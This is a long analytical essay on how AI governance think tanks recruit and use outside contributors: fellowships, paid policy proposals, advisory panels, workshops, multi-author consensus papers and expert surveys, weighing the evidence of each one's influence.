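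The page gives each affiliate's job but not what they do for GovAI, whether it pays them or how long the affiliation lasts. Several used to work there, including Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI and now works on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Seger, who was a Research Scholar before she joined the Tony Blair Institute. For former staff, the title may mostly reflect that past work, so a long list of eminent affiliates is weak evidence of how many people currently help GovAI.

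Some affiliates do collaborate. Stephen Clare, for example, co-wrote a 2025 paper with GovAI researchers on how countries might share the benefits of AI. Other cases are less clear. GovAI's publication list includes *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but only one of the paper's four authors, Lennart Heim, appears on the current team page. Heim is an adjunct fellow whose main posts are at RAND, a much larger American research institute that could reasonably list the same paper. Adding up the publications of several think tanks therefore risks counting such papers twice.

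### Selection or training?

About 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship ended, according to its annual report. Most of the others were in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. The figure must exclude the 2025 fellows, because GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026, less than a year after the first of them had finished. It might not hold now that GovAI takes more than twice as many people as before. The report doesn't give the number of alumni covered or define "longer-term".

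The main problem with judging GovAI's fellowships by their placement rates is that GovAI selects people who seriously want a career in AI governance. Many of them would presumably have found one anyway, so a fellowship that chose its fellows well could have a high placement rate even if it taught them nothing.

Some fellows already have experience in AI policy when they arrive. Ben Carroll, a 2026 senior fellow at IAPS, works on national security policy at the AI Security Institute. If he still works at the institute in a year, a simple count of alumni in AI policy jobs will include him. At least four of the 27 IAPS fellows of 2025 had already worked with GovAI or held a fellowship there.

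Dave Banerjee was one of the four. Before IAPS he had attended a five-week technical course, done a research project through a second programme and become a summer fellow at GovAI. At IAPS he wrote a report on how to keep AI systems free of tampering and hidden loyalties, and he is now a researcher there, so all four programmes could count him as a success.

Doing more than one fellowship is common. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn data on more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships. Of the 118 GovAI alumni in the dataset, 24 had done at least one other fellowship. The true share could be quite different, because the dataset covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which its compiler estimates is a third to a half of all alumni.

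A fellowship can also help people without teaching them much, because employers trust its name. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. These answers suggest that much of the benefit comes from reputation and contacts, though engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, according to the unsigned analysis of the survey.

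To separate the effect of a fellowship's training from the effect of selecting strong candidates, a think tank could start by following up the people it rejected after the final interview. Suppose that 60 of every 100 fellows had AI governance jobs a year later, compared with 45 of every 100 rejected finalists. The fellowship would then account for about 15 of the 60 jobs, and probably fewer, since the think tank presumably chose the stronger finalists.

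Drawing lots among borderline candidates, as GCRI could have done, would remove that last bias, but the numbers are small. Even with 100 people in each group, a gap of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Because a lottery for 30 places a year would take many years to produce a clear answer, there is good reason to start early.

AI safety programmes rarely publish comparisons between their participants and the applicants they rejected. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, covered 17 programmes, including MATS. None had published a comparison with a control group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. GovAI was not among the 17, but its annual report contains no such comparison. GovAI recently built its first full database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve its selection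 and career support. Adding rejected finalists to the database would cost little compared with running the fellowship.

The best available evidence comes from outside AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Sciepura, Wall and Linos, 2025) studied 2,141 applicants to four American public-sector fellowships, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program, according to the People Lab's *All Projects*. It used professional profiles to follow careers over 19 years. Its difference-in-differences method compares the change in fellows' employment after the programme with the change among finalists who did not become fellows. This cancels out any fixed difference between the two groups, such as one having been more drawn to government from the start.

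Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than the other finalists to hold a government job in the year after the programme. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), a policy brief on the study, reports that the gap then shrank but lasted for at least eight years. Higher overall employment among fellows did not explain the gap, so the programmes seem to have changed where people worked.

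The method cannot rule out that selectors picked people who were about to move towards government anyway, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate also may not carry over to AI think tanks. The public-sector programmes gave people experience in government, and many could presumably stay on where they were. A GovAI fellow normally spends three months in a think tank and then has to find a job somewhere else. The study makes it plausible that such a fellowship brings some people into the field who would have stayed out, but the effect could easily be much smaller than 30 points.

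Other fellowships would also complicate a study of GovAI. A finalist rejected by GovAI may go to IAPS instead, do well there and end up in the same kind of job as a GovAI fellow. The comparison would then measure what GovAI adds to a field with several fellowships, which is less than a fellowship would add if it were the only one. That smaller number is the relevant one for a donor deciding whether to pay for another 20 places at GovAI.

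Even a perfect lottery would show only what happened to the people in it. If the AI Security Institute has ten vacancies and GovAI's alumni take three of them, three other candidates do not get those jobs. The institute gains only if the alumni are better at the work than the people it would otherwise have hired. A fellow who would have worked there anyway might also do the job better because of what they learned at GovAI, but a count of job titles would not measure that.

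## Paying outside authors for policy proposals

Some think tanks pay outsiders to write short policy proposals. Someone who can't leave a job for a three-month fellowship may still have time to write one. The think tank chooses the ideas, edits the drafts, and introduces the authors to people who could fund or adopt the proposals. Two American examples are the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb.

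### The Launch Sequence

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) is a collection of proposals for AI projects in science and security that companies have too little incentive to build quickly. The first 16 proposals came from people IFP invited, and most appeared in August 2025. In January 2026, IFP opened the collection to proposals from anyone, with no deadline.

An author first sends a pitch of 200 to 400 words, which must explain the problem, why the market won't solve it soon enough, and what exactly to build. IFP picks the best pitches and asks their authors for a more detailed outline. If the outline is promising, IFP helps the author turn it into a project plan of under 2,000 words, providing research support, editing and comments from outside experts. IFP expects this to take 8 to 14 weeks and pays the author $10,000 on publication. It then introduces the author to philanthropic funders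 and policymakers, and helps find someone to lead or co-lead the project. It claims no rights over the idea and no share in any company that results.

People who have an idea but no time to write a plan can send only the pitch. If IFP publishes another author's plan based on the pitch, the person who sent it gets credit and $1,000. IFP also pays $1,000 for recommending someone who becomes an author.

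Five advisers help vet the ideas: Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy; Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British government research funder; Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive; George Church, a Harvard geneticist; and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The 2026 call came with a long list of projects IFP wanted to see, including better tools for delivering gene therapies to particular tissues. The collection's page lists only one project added since the call, The Deliverome Project (May 2026), which is about delivering precision medicines. It may have started as an outsider's pitch, but the overlap suggests that IFP's own interests strongly influence what it publishes.

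### What became of the first 16 proposals

In the January 2026 call, IFP reported progress on nine of the 16 proposals. Four had attracted new money or the interest of legislators.

The largest success was X-Labs, a proposal by Caleb Watney for funding independent research organisations. According to IFP, it inspired a bipartisan bill and Tech Labs, a programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. Tech Labs would provide up to $1 billion over five years, with each organisation receiving $10 million to $50 million a year (IFP 2026). But Watney is a co-founder of IFP, so X-Labs doesn't show that the think tank can find and promote an outsider's idea. FAS had also promoted a similar idea, "focused research organisations", since 2020, and the White House endorsed them in its AI Action Plan in July 2025, before *The Launch Sequence* appeared.

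A new philanthropic fund is more clearly linked to the collection. It will buy the technical documents that companies prepare when applying for drug approval, so that researchers and AI models can learn from them. IFP says the fund is based on one of its proposals, Biotech's Lost Archive, and the fund's purpose is so specific that coincidence is unlikely.

Herbie Bradley, who proposed using AI to remove a common type of security flaw from open-source software, won grants to explore founding a non-profit to do it. Some of the money came from IFP itself, so the grants are only partial evidence that the proposal persuaded anyone else. The fourth proposal, for automated checks of whether scientific findings replicate, had led to a draft bill that nobody had yet introduced.

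IFP's evidence for the other five is that their authors were "continuing to build their solutions". Sella Nevo, for example, was working at RAND on protecting AI systems from attacks by foreign states. Such authors may have been describing work they would have done anyway. If so, their proposals are more credible, but the results are harder to attribute to IFP.

### The Federation's sprint and fellowship

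FAS used a similar model for legislation in 2024. *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* invited ideas that Congress could adopt, with a deadline of 29 March. Selected authors spent three to four hours a week from mid-April developing their ideas, with help from a staff mentor, an editor, and meetings with experienced policymakers. FAS paid $1,500 per accepted proposal. It hoped to arrange for authors to pitch to congressional staff, but warned that it could not guarantee anyone would take up their recommendations.

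The sprint produced 15 memos, which FAS's *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) groups by subject: six on education, four on research and innovation, three on trust and safety, and two on healthcare. Not all the authors were outsiders. Langevin (2024) mentions in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* that her FAS colleague Alex Srdanovic wrote the memo proposing a charitable foundation to support NIST, the US standards agency.

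A later call, FAS's *Policy Sprint*, sought memos on fair and trustworthy AI by November 2025. FAS ran it with the Kapor Foundation and an advisory group of technologists and civil society leaders. Each memo had to address a specific harm, such as bias in hiring or housing, and name the federal, state, local or tribal government body that should act. The fee was $2,000 per memo, however many authors it had.

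FAS also offers a part-time fellowship for people who want to spend longer promoting an idea. In its first round, from January to June 2025, FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* gave preference to people who had already written for the sprint or another FAS programme. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced six memos by six fellows, on subjects including AI in the command of nuclear weapons and grants to help state governments deal with AI threats.

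The 2026 round runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows write a memo and a plan for getting it adopted, and attend a retreat in California and a closing event in Washington. The new terms, also titled *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, no longer give preference to earlier authors. More than 3,700 people applied, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Even if FAS took four times as many fellows as in 2025, it rejected over 99% of applicants. It had only 23 days between the deadline and the first day of the fellowship to review the applications, which would have taken more than 600 hours at ten minutes each.

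| Programme | Payment | Author's time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's Launch Sequence, 2026 | $10,000 on publication | 8–14 weeks, alongside a job | Project plan, under 2,000 words |
| FAS legislation sprint, 2024 | $1,500 per proposal | About 10 weeks at 3–4 hours a week | Legislative memo, usually 1,000–3,000 words |
| FAS fellowship, 2026–27 | $5,000 | 5 months at about 5 hours a week | Policy memo and advocacy plan |
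| GovAI's Washington fellowship, summer 2026 | $21,000 | 12 weeks, normally full-time | Research project |

The last row comes from GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. For a 40-hour week, GovAI pays about $44 an hour, which is close to the rates of the two FAS programmes. The FAS fellowship pays about $50 an hour, and the sprint pays a single author $38 to $50. IFP probably pays more per hour, because its $10,000 would cover 200 hours at $50 an hour, or 14 to 25 hours a week, which few people with a full-time job could manage. But unlike fellows, IFP's authors earn nothing if IFP drops their plan before publication.

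### One memo's path through Congress

One of the sprint's memos, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents. Companies, researchers and the public could report failures, security breaches and dangerous capabilities to a central hub, probably at NIST. Reporting would be voluntary and could be confidential, and employees who reported a credible threat would have legal protection against retaliation. One model was aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the American aviation regulator so that people can report safety problems to a neutral body. The memo estimated that the AI hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

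All four authors were from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Robusto (2024), in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, notes that members of ARI's policy and government affairs teams took part in the sprint. They could approach Congress without help from the Federation of American Scientists.

FAS published the memo on 25 June 2024. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced a bill on the same subject on 20 September, according to the official record of U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). The published memo came too late to be the source of the bill, because another think tank had already urged Congress to pass it, by name, on 20 May, in ITIF's *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). ARI must have sent FAS its pitch by the end of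 March, and ARI's staff may have discussed the idea with Ross's office that spring, but her announcement of the bill's progress, Office of Congresswoman Ross' *Passed Out of House Science Committee*, mentions neither ARI nor FAS.

The bill was also much more modest than the memo. It told NIST to extend its database of software vulnerabilities to AI, bring experts together to study incident reporting, and send its findings to Congress, but it did not create a reporting hub. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote on 25 September, the last action listed in Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

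ARI tried again with the next Congress, repeating the call for a voluntary hub in its *Policy Recommendations*. In June 2026, Ross introduced a successor bill that came much closer to this proposal. According to the House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would set up a voluntary reporting programme and support a national database. The summary does not mention protection for whistleblowers.

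The timing and the match are better in this case, and ARI's recommendations to Congress are a plausible channel of influence. But a reporting programme is also an obvious next step after a bill to study reporting, so Ross might have proposed it without ARI. FAS's contribution is even harder to establish, because ARI would presumably have lobbied for the hub even without taking part in the sprint.

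The full House has probably not voted on the successor bill either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that the House Science Committee had approved 11 AI bills in July and that none had reached the floor. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of Ross's 2024 bill, said Congress could combine the pending AI bills for a vote in December.

Some legislators now want to go further than the memo, which argued for a voluntary incident reporting system. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous incidents within seven days. If the bill passes, the United States will have a reporting system run by the Department of Commerce, but because it would be compulsory, it would be weak evidence of the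 memo's influence.

### Endorsing a bill is different from writing its idea

In September 2024, a House committee approved three AI bills that FAS had endorsed. FAS's *Three Artificial Intelligence Bills Endorsed by Federation of American Scientists Advance* (2024) says that FAS endorsed the bills for their strengths. It does not claim that FAS supplied the ideas, though a reader who knows that FAS had just published 15 legislative memos could easily assume so.

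The Expanding AI Voices Act would have codified and enlarged an existing NSF programme that helps colleges serving under-represented groups do AI research. One of the sprint's memos mentions that programme as already running, so the basic idea can't have come from the sprint. The NSF AI Education Act and one of the memos both included training for teachers, but many people were proposing that in 2024. The Small Business AI Act directed NIST to produce guidance for small firms, and none of the 15 memos was about that.

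None of the three bills became law before that Congress ended. The sponsors of the small business bill introduced a new version in the next Congress. It passed the House in early 2026 and went to the Senate, according to FedScoop's *NIST bill for small business AI assistance passes House*. FAS's support may have helped, but the bill did not come from FAS's work with outside authors.

FAS's proposal for a NIST foundation is a closer case, because FAS both published a memo on it and endorsed a bill to create one. But Representative Haley Stevens introduced that bill in June 2024, the same month FAS was publishing the sprint's memos. IFP also had a paper on the idea that month, and the FAS memo cites it. Dozens of organisations endorsed the bill.

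FAS has a stronger claim to have influenced the White House. In 2025 it sent the government recommendations, developed with sprint contributors and others, for the AI Action Plan. The plan then proposed a set of tools to help agencies buy AI systems, and FAS wrote that this "closely mirrors our recommendation". The recommendation did match the plan and had gone directly to the people drafting it, although other groups had also sent advice. However, none of the sprint's 15 memos was about government purchasing, so the recommendation probably came from FAS's staff or its other contributors.

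### Which people and ideas this model suits

By paying for individual proposals, a think tank can recruit people who would never apply for a full-time fellowship, such as laboratory directors, schoolteachers or government scientists. These people often know the practical obstacles to an idea better than full-time policy researchers. They also keep their jobs, where they may be able to carry out the proposal themselves if nobody else adopts it.

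The disadvantage is that someone with a full-time job has little time for new research, and the editors don't ask for much of it. A sprint author who put in 40 hours could write up what they already knew but could hardly run a survey or collect new data. The fee may also matter less than it seems. If ARI's four authors had split the $1,500 equally, each would have received $375, which is unlikely to have persuaded people already paid to work on AI policy to write the memo. FAS's name and contacts were probably the main attractions.

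The selection rules also favour certain kinds of ideas. FAS wanted legislation that was "bipartisan and pragmatic", which excludes good proposals that only one party would support. IFP wants projects that someone can start building. When it introduces its security proposals, IFP accepts the criticism that many AI safety ideas depend on "brittle, top-down control", such as licences for large models. It favours defensive technology instead, so an author who believes in licensing would do better to pitch elsewhere.

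This model suits open-ended research least, because authors need to have an answer before they can write IFP's 400-word pitch. Amelia Michael's GovAI comparison of data centre costs, for example, began with a question.

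## Advisory panels, workshops, expert surveys and joint papers

Besides paying individual authors to write up single ideas, think tanks sometimes ask dozens of outsiders about the same question and combine their answers into one text. The contributors' names make the text look authoritative, but experts rarely agree on everything, so someone has to decide what to print where they differ.

### Advisory panels

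The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, has an advisory committee for its AI Governance Lab. Members include Deb Raji of the Mozilla Foundation, Dave Willner of Stanford, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, and Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. CDT says the members advise on the lab's priorities and substantive work.

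The members serve in a personal capacity, and CDT names their employers only to identify them. Solaiman's advice therefore doesn't commit Hugging Face to anything, and CDT can't claim the company's support for a paper she has commented on. This makes recruitment easier, because employers are more likely to let staff give advice that doesn't bind the company. But Solaiman still has a conflict of interest when the lab writes about open models, because Hugging Face depends on people sharing models.

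A panel like this can change what a think tank works on and improve its drafts. Raji has published research on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks, so she could warn the lab that a test it relies on doesn't measure what its name suggests. But CDT's description of the panel doesn't include a power to approve or block publications, and the staff can presumably overrule any member. A member who objects strongly can resign or criticise the lab in public, though few would do so over a small disagreement about a draft.

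Outsiders usually can't tell how much a panel changed a draft. The Future Society's drafts received more than 400 comments, which shows that its experts were active but not how many comments led to changes. A think tank could publish the comments with its replies, as some journals do with referees' reports. It should at least keep its list of advisers up to date. CDT's undated page still lists Gabriel Nicholas as a research fellow at the lab, but a 2026 report lists someone of that name at Anthropic, so the committee's membership may have changed too.

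### Workshops and the Chatham House Rule

Many AI policy workshops follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London think tank that devised it. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets people speak more freely about their employers, funders or governments.

In May 2023, GovAI researchers held a one-hour online workshop on how AI developers could create and adopt best practices for safety. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the main points. Twenty-one people attended, and the seven authors moderated and took notes. Participants said that a developer might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same. They also raised legal obstacles. Cooperation between developers might break competition law, and if a company found and disclosed a risk, the disclosure might later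 be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit.

Without attribution, readers can't judge how much a speaker knew. A remark about the lawsuit problem is evidence of how developers behave if it came from a company employee who had seen the problem stop a disclosure, but it may be only a guess if it came from an academic.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) suggests that trusted intermediaries could pass confidential company data to scientists, and cites an unnamed workshop participant who saw "meaningful interest from industry" in the idea. The participant could have been a developer's head of policy or somebody who hoped to run such an intermediary, and the head of policy would be a much better source.

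The Rule also gives a lot of control to whoever writes the summary, since a participant who feels misrepresented can't complain publicly without giving up their anonymity. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, addressed this openly in its summary of a 2024 Singapore workshop for more than 20 researchers and professionals, warning that the summary reflects "some common views" and that participants do not necessarily endorse all of it. But readers can't tell whether a common view was held by 18 people or eight. Organisers could hold a secret ballot on the main points and publish the totals, which would show how much support each point had without identifying anyone.

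### A paper with 24 authors

The workshop that Pouget and colleagues drew on took place in July 2024. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign policy think tank, held it with Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, also under the Chatham House Rule. Participants discussed how countries could reach scientific agreement on the risks of AI. Britain had commissioned an international scientific report, but the report's one-year mandate was running out, and the United Nations was negotiating a scientific panel of its own.

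Carnegie published the paper on 27 August, so the authors had at most eight weeks after the workshop to finish it. The lead authors, Hadrien Pouget of Carnegie and Claire Dennis of GovAI, were listed in random order. Jon Bateman and Robert Trager, who were instrumental in convening the workshop, were core contributors. The other 20 authors appear in nearly alphabetical order, with no note of what each did. Carnegie mistakenly left one of them, Haydn Belfield, off the original version and added him later.

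The paper mainly argues that no single institution can produce an assessment that is fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to governments everywhere. Governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken the findings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line, takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. Relying only on peer-reviewed research would leave out much of the latest evidence on AI, a lot of which companies keep private.

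Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Another organisation would host a narrower report, written every year by independent scientists, on the risks of the most advanced systems. The two groups would share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

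A note at the top of the paper warns that, with so many authors, "authorship does not imply agreement with every point". Readers don't learn which points were in dispute. On the awkward question of who should host the annual report, the paper rates three candidates and doesn't choose between them:

- the network of national AI safety institutes, which it rates weak on global inclusiveness
- the OECD, strong on competence but mixed on everything else
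- the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, strong on independence but of uncertain competence.

The 24 authors may all have been undecided, or each candidate may have had eight firm supporters, which would make a decision much harder to reach. The British-commissioned report handled one disagreement better. Its interim version included a short dissent from Ireland's representative, who found the general tone "excessively negative", so readers knew who disagreed and about what.

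The 24 authors also came from fewer organisations than a reader might assume. Four were from Carnegie and four from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on UN policy. Only one worked for a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, and only one for an AI developer, Cohere, at its non-profit research lab.

#### What happened to the recommendations

The UN did set up a panel, but the idea predated the paper. Pouget and colleagues noted that it was already in drafts of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the idea to a UN advisory body and describes how Costa Rica and Spain then led difficult negotiations over the details.

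The UN also seems to have rejected the paper's main advice on the panel's design. The 40 members serve three-year terms, independently of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. This arrangement is closer to the scientist-led model the paper warned against than to the IPCC. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027.

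The recommendation to keep a separate annual report did better. A new edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026 with a secretariat from the UK's AI Security Institute. This matches the paper's suggestion that the British-led process continue until something permanent replaced it. But a project with government backing and a respected chair might well have continued without the paper. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's 24 authors, had already been a writer on the British-commissioned report, so the link also ran from the report to the paper.

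Trager wrote a follow-up, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), with only two colleagues. They revised their proposal to take account of a UN negotiating draft issued 40 days earlier. They also marked Julia Morse as the primary author, so a diplomat with questions about the proposal would have known whom to contact.

### The Singapore Consensus

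Over 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which updates a 2025 version. Staff for the project came from Singapore's digital regulator, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

The organisers based their draft on the 2025 text, the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. They sent it to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in May 2026. Three lead writers and four other coordinators then handled several rounds of written and spoken feedback. The aim was to keep the points most participants agreed on. The description of this process does not include a vote or a way to record dissent.

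The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. People from so many competing companies rarely put their names to one document about safety. The subject made this easier, because the consensus covers technical research and excludes research on AI policy. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and safeguards that users can't easily strip out of a downloadable model. Few people who work on AI safety would object to more research on either. The document describes sharing such research as putting companies at little or no competitive disadvantage. Pouget and colleagues had a harder task, because they had to say which institution should do what.

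Some claims in the Singapore document are more contentious. One is that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". Another is that better methods aren't enough unless developers face stronger incentives and accountability. An engineer who commented only on the benchmarks section might reject both claims, but the list of contributors doesn't distinguish that engineer from someone who helped write them.

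The UN's panel set a stricter standard for its preliminary report. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That makes the included findings more credible, but the report could omit a serious risk on which experts are evenly split.

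### Two expert surveys

A survey can measure disagreement that a joint text hides, because each person answers separately. Jonas Schuett of GovAI led two surveys of opinion on AI governance. The second, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), was a joint project with the OECD and Oxford. In both, respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

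| | Best practices survey | Thresholds survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | April–May 2023 | September–October 2024 |
| People invited | 92 | 379 |
| People who took part | 51 (55.4%) | 166 (43.8%) |
| Statements | 50 | 98 |
| Highest average rating | 1.9: developers should assess risks before releasing a model | 1.56: outsiders should be able to verify thresholds |
| Lowest average rating | 0.4: developers should notify each other before a release | −1.43: AI companies alone should set thresholds |

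#### Best practices, 2023

The 2023 survey now mainly records what a small field believed soon after GPT-4 came out. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Ninety-eight per cent supported outside audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities and several other measures.

The wording encouraged agreement. The proposals included "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models and a pause in development if a model showed "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A cautious academic and an impatient executive could accept both while disagreeing about what is appropriate or sufficient. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but thought it useful for identifying practices to work out in detail later. That is reasonable, as long as nobody cites the 98% as support for a particular audit law. Luca Righetti's reviewers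 gave separate numerical estimates of epidemic risk, which was a tougher test of agreement.

Employees of AI developers agreed more with the statements (1.54 on average) than academics did (1.16). But the reported significance test overstates how certain this difference is, because it must have treated every rating as a separate observation. With 25 respondents from developers and 13 from academia, a test comparing one average per person could give a statistic of at most 25 × 13 = 325, and the reported figure is 325,295. One person's 45 or so ratings tend to be correlated, so they carry less information than ratings from 45 different people.

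The order of events may also have affected the results. The workshop took place three days before the survey closed, and its moderators reminded participants to fill in the questionnaire, so some respondents may have answered after an hour of discussing how to implement such practices.

#### Thresholds, 2024–25

In the second survey, a threshold is a predefined point beyond which a developer must take extra precautions. It could be a level of risk, a dangerous capability or the amount of computing power used in training. Participants wanted several kinds of threshold, set by panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could influence the process.

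The statement that some thresholds should depend on computing power averaged only 0.28 and drew the widest spread of answers. Private-sector respondents also differed from everyone else on whether to use such thresholds to pick out models for closer inspection, averaging −0.17 compared with 0.79.

That gap probably comes from the answers of just 12 people in the private sector and 33 elsewhere, because all five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues published for such comparisons are exact multiples of 1/12, and all five for the other sectors are exact multiples of 1/33. The number of answers per statement also fell from about 160 at the start of the survey to about 113 at the end. The chart of the sample shows 116 people who finished and 55 who didn't, which adds up to 171 rather than 166.

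The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so a respondent who thought them useless could still agree that outsiders should be able to verify any that existed. A parallel public consultation with 45 participants used open questions. Some participants in both the survey and the consultation doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. Consultation participants recommended *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Schuett had co-written, more often than any other paper.

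The survey had a direct route to decision-makers because the OECD helped to run it. Schuett, Trager and an OECD official presented early results to an OECD expert group in November 2024, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025). The OECD later cited the survey in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post connected with a summit in Paris. This shows that the results reached an influential audience, but not that any government set a threshold because of them. The EU had written a threshold for computing power into its AI Act before the survey began.

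### How the choice of invitees can produce agreement

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI policy and half of them want governments to license large AI models. A think tank that supports licensing invites the 100 people it knows best. Because people tend to know others who think like them, 80 of the 100 are in favour. Supporters are also more eager to reply, so 60% do, compared with 40% of opponents.

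| Group | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Invited | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Replied | 48 | 8 | 86% |

The think tank can truthfully report a response rate of 56% and agreement of 86%, although the field is evenly divided. Most of the distortion comes from the choice of whom to invite, since 80% of those invited were in favour.

These invented figures were chosen to resemble those of the 2023 survey, but they don't show that its results were wrong. Some of its findings would hold despite any bias in who replied. Fifty of the 51 respondents supported outside audits, so even if all 41 people who didn't reply were opposed, 54% of those invited would still have been in favour.

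Such a calculation cannot account for people who were never invited. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their invitation list was probably biased towards experts they knew, and suggested including people from aviation and nuclear safety next time. At least 11 of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind. One of them, Allan Dafoe, had founded GovAI, and another named respondent, Trager, worked at GovAI.

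The thresholds survey reached further, with 268 invitations going to the OECD's own network of experts and 111 to other AI researchers. Still, about 61% of respondents who gave a location lived in three rich countries, the United States, Britain and France.

The second survey found more disagreement than the first, which may be due to its questions rather than its wider invitations. It offered rival answers to the same question, such as that companies alone or governments alone should set thresholds, and nobody could consistently agree with both. In the first survey, in 2023, a respondent could have agreed with all 50 statements without contradiction. A think tank that wants to find out where experts differ should include rival answers in its survey.

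### What a long author list shows

A long author list shows that many people agreed to be named on a paper, but not how many refused. Think tanks rarely publish the number of people they asked, so readers usually can't tell whether 24 authors were drawn from 30 people or from 200. The first would suggest wide support, and the second would suggest the opposite.

Some joint papers show each author's role. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* has authors from 18 institutions and uses symbols to mark the primary authors, the main co-authors and the senior author. Readers can see who shaped the argument, but not who disagreed.

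Having many authors can also help a paper reach more readers, since each has colleagues and an employer who may promote it. LawAI, where one of the 24 authors worked, lists the paper by Pouget and colleagues among its own research articles. The listing widens the paper's audience but adds no evidence that its recommendations are right.

Agreement means more when it comes from people with opposing interests and when the claim is specific enough that acting on it would disadvantage some of them. In the thresholds survey, even private-sector respondents leaned slightly towards requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crossed a capability threshold. Their support was mild, averaging 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else, but it is more informative than near-unanimous support for "appropriate" restrictions because the rule would bind companies.

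Several documents that agree may share contributors. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN's panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stuart Russell answered the 2023 survey, gave feedback on the thresholds survey and also sits on the Singapore committee. Trager answered the 2023 survey, co-wrote the thresholds survey and was a core contributor to the Carnegie paper. A policymaker who treats these texts as independent confirmations would count some people's opinions three times.

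## Results in cooperation between AI developers

At GovAI's workshop in May 2023, participants said that an AI developer might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same. GCRI had already reviewed the research on that problem, and later in 2023 Jonas Schuett of GovAI co-wrote a scheme for developers to jointly stop dangerous work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, which raises the question of whether this research influenced them.

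### Why companies rush

Suppose two companies are building similar AI models. Each can either take care, by testing for longer before it trains or releases a model, or rush. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting its profits and its share of the risk of a disaster.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
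| **A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

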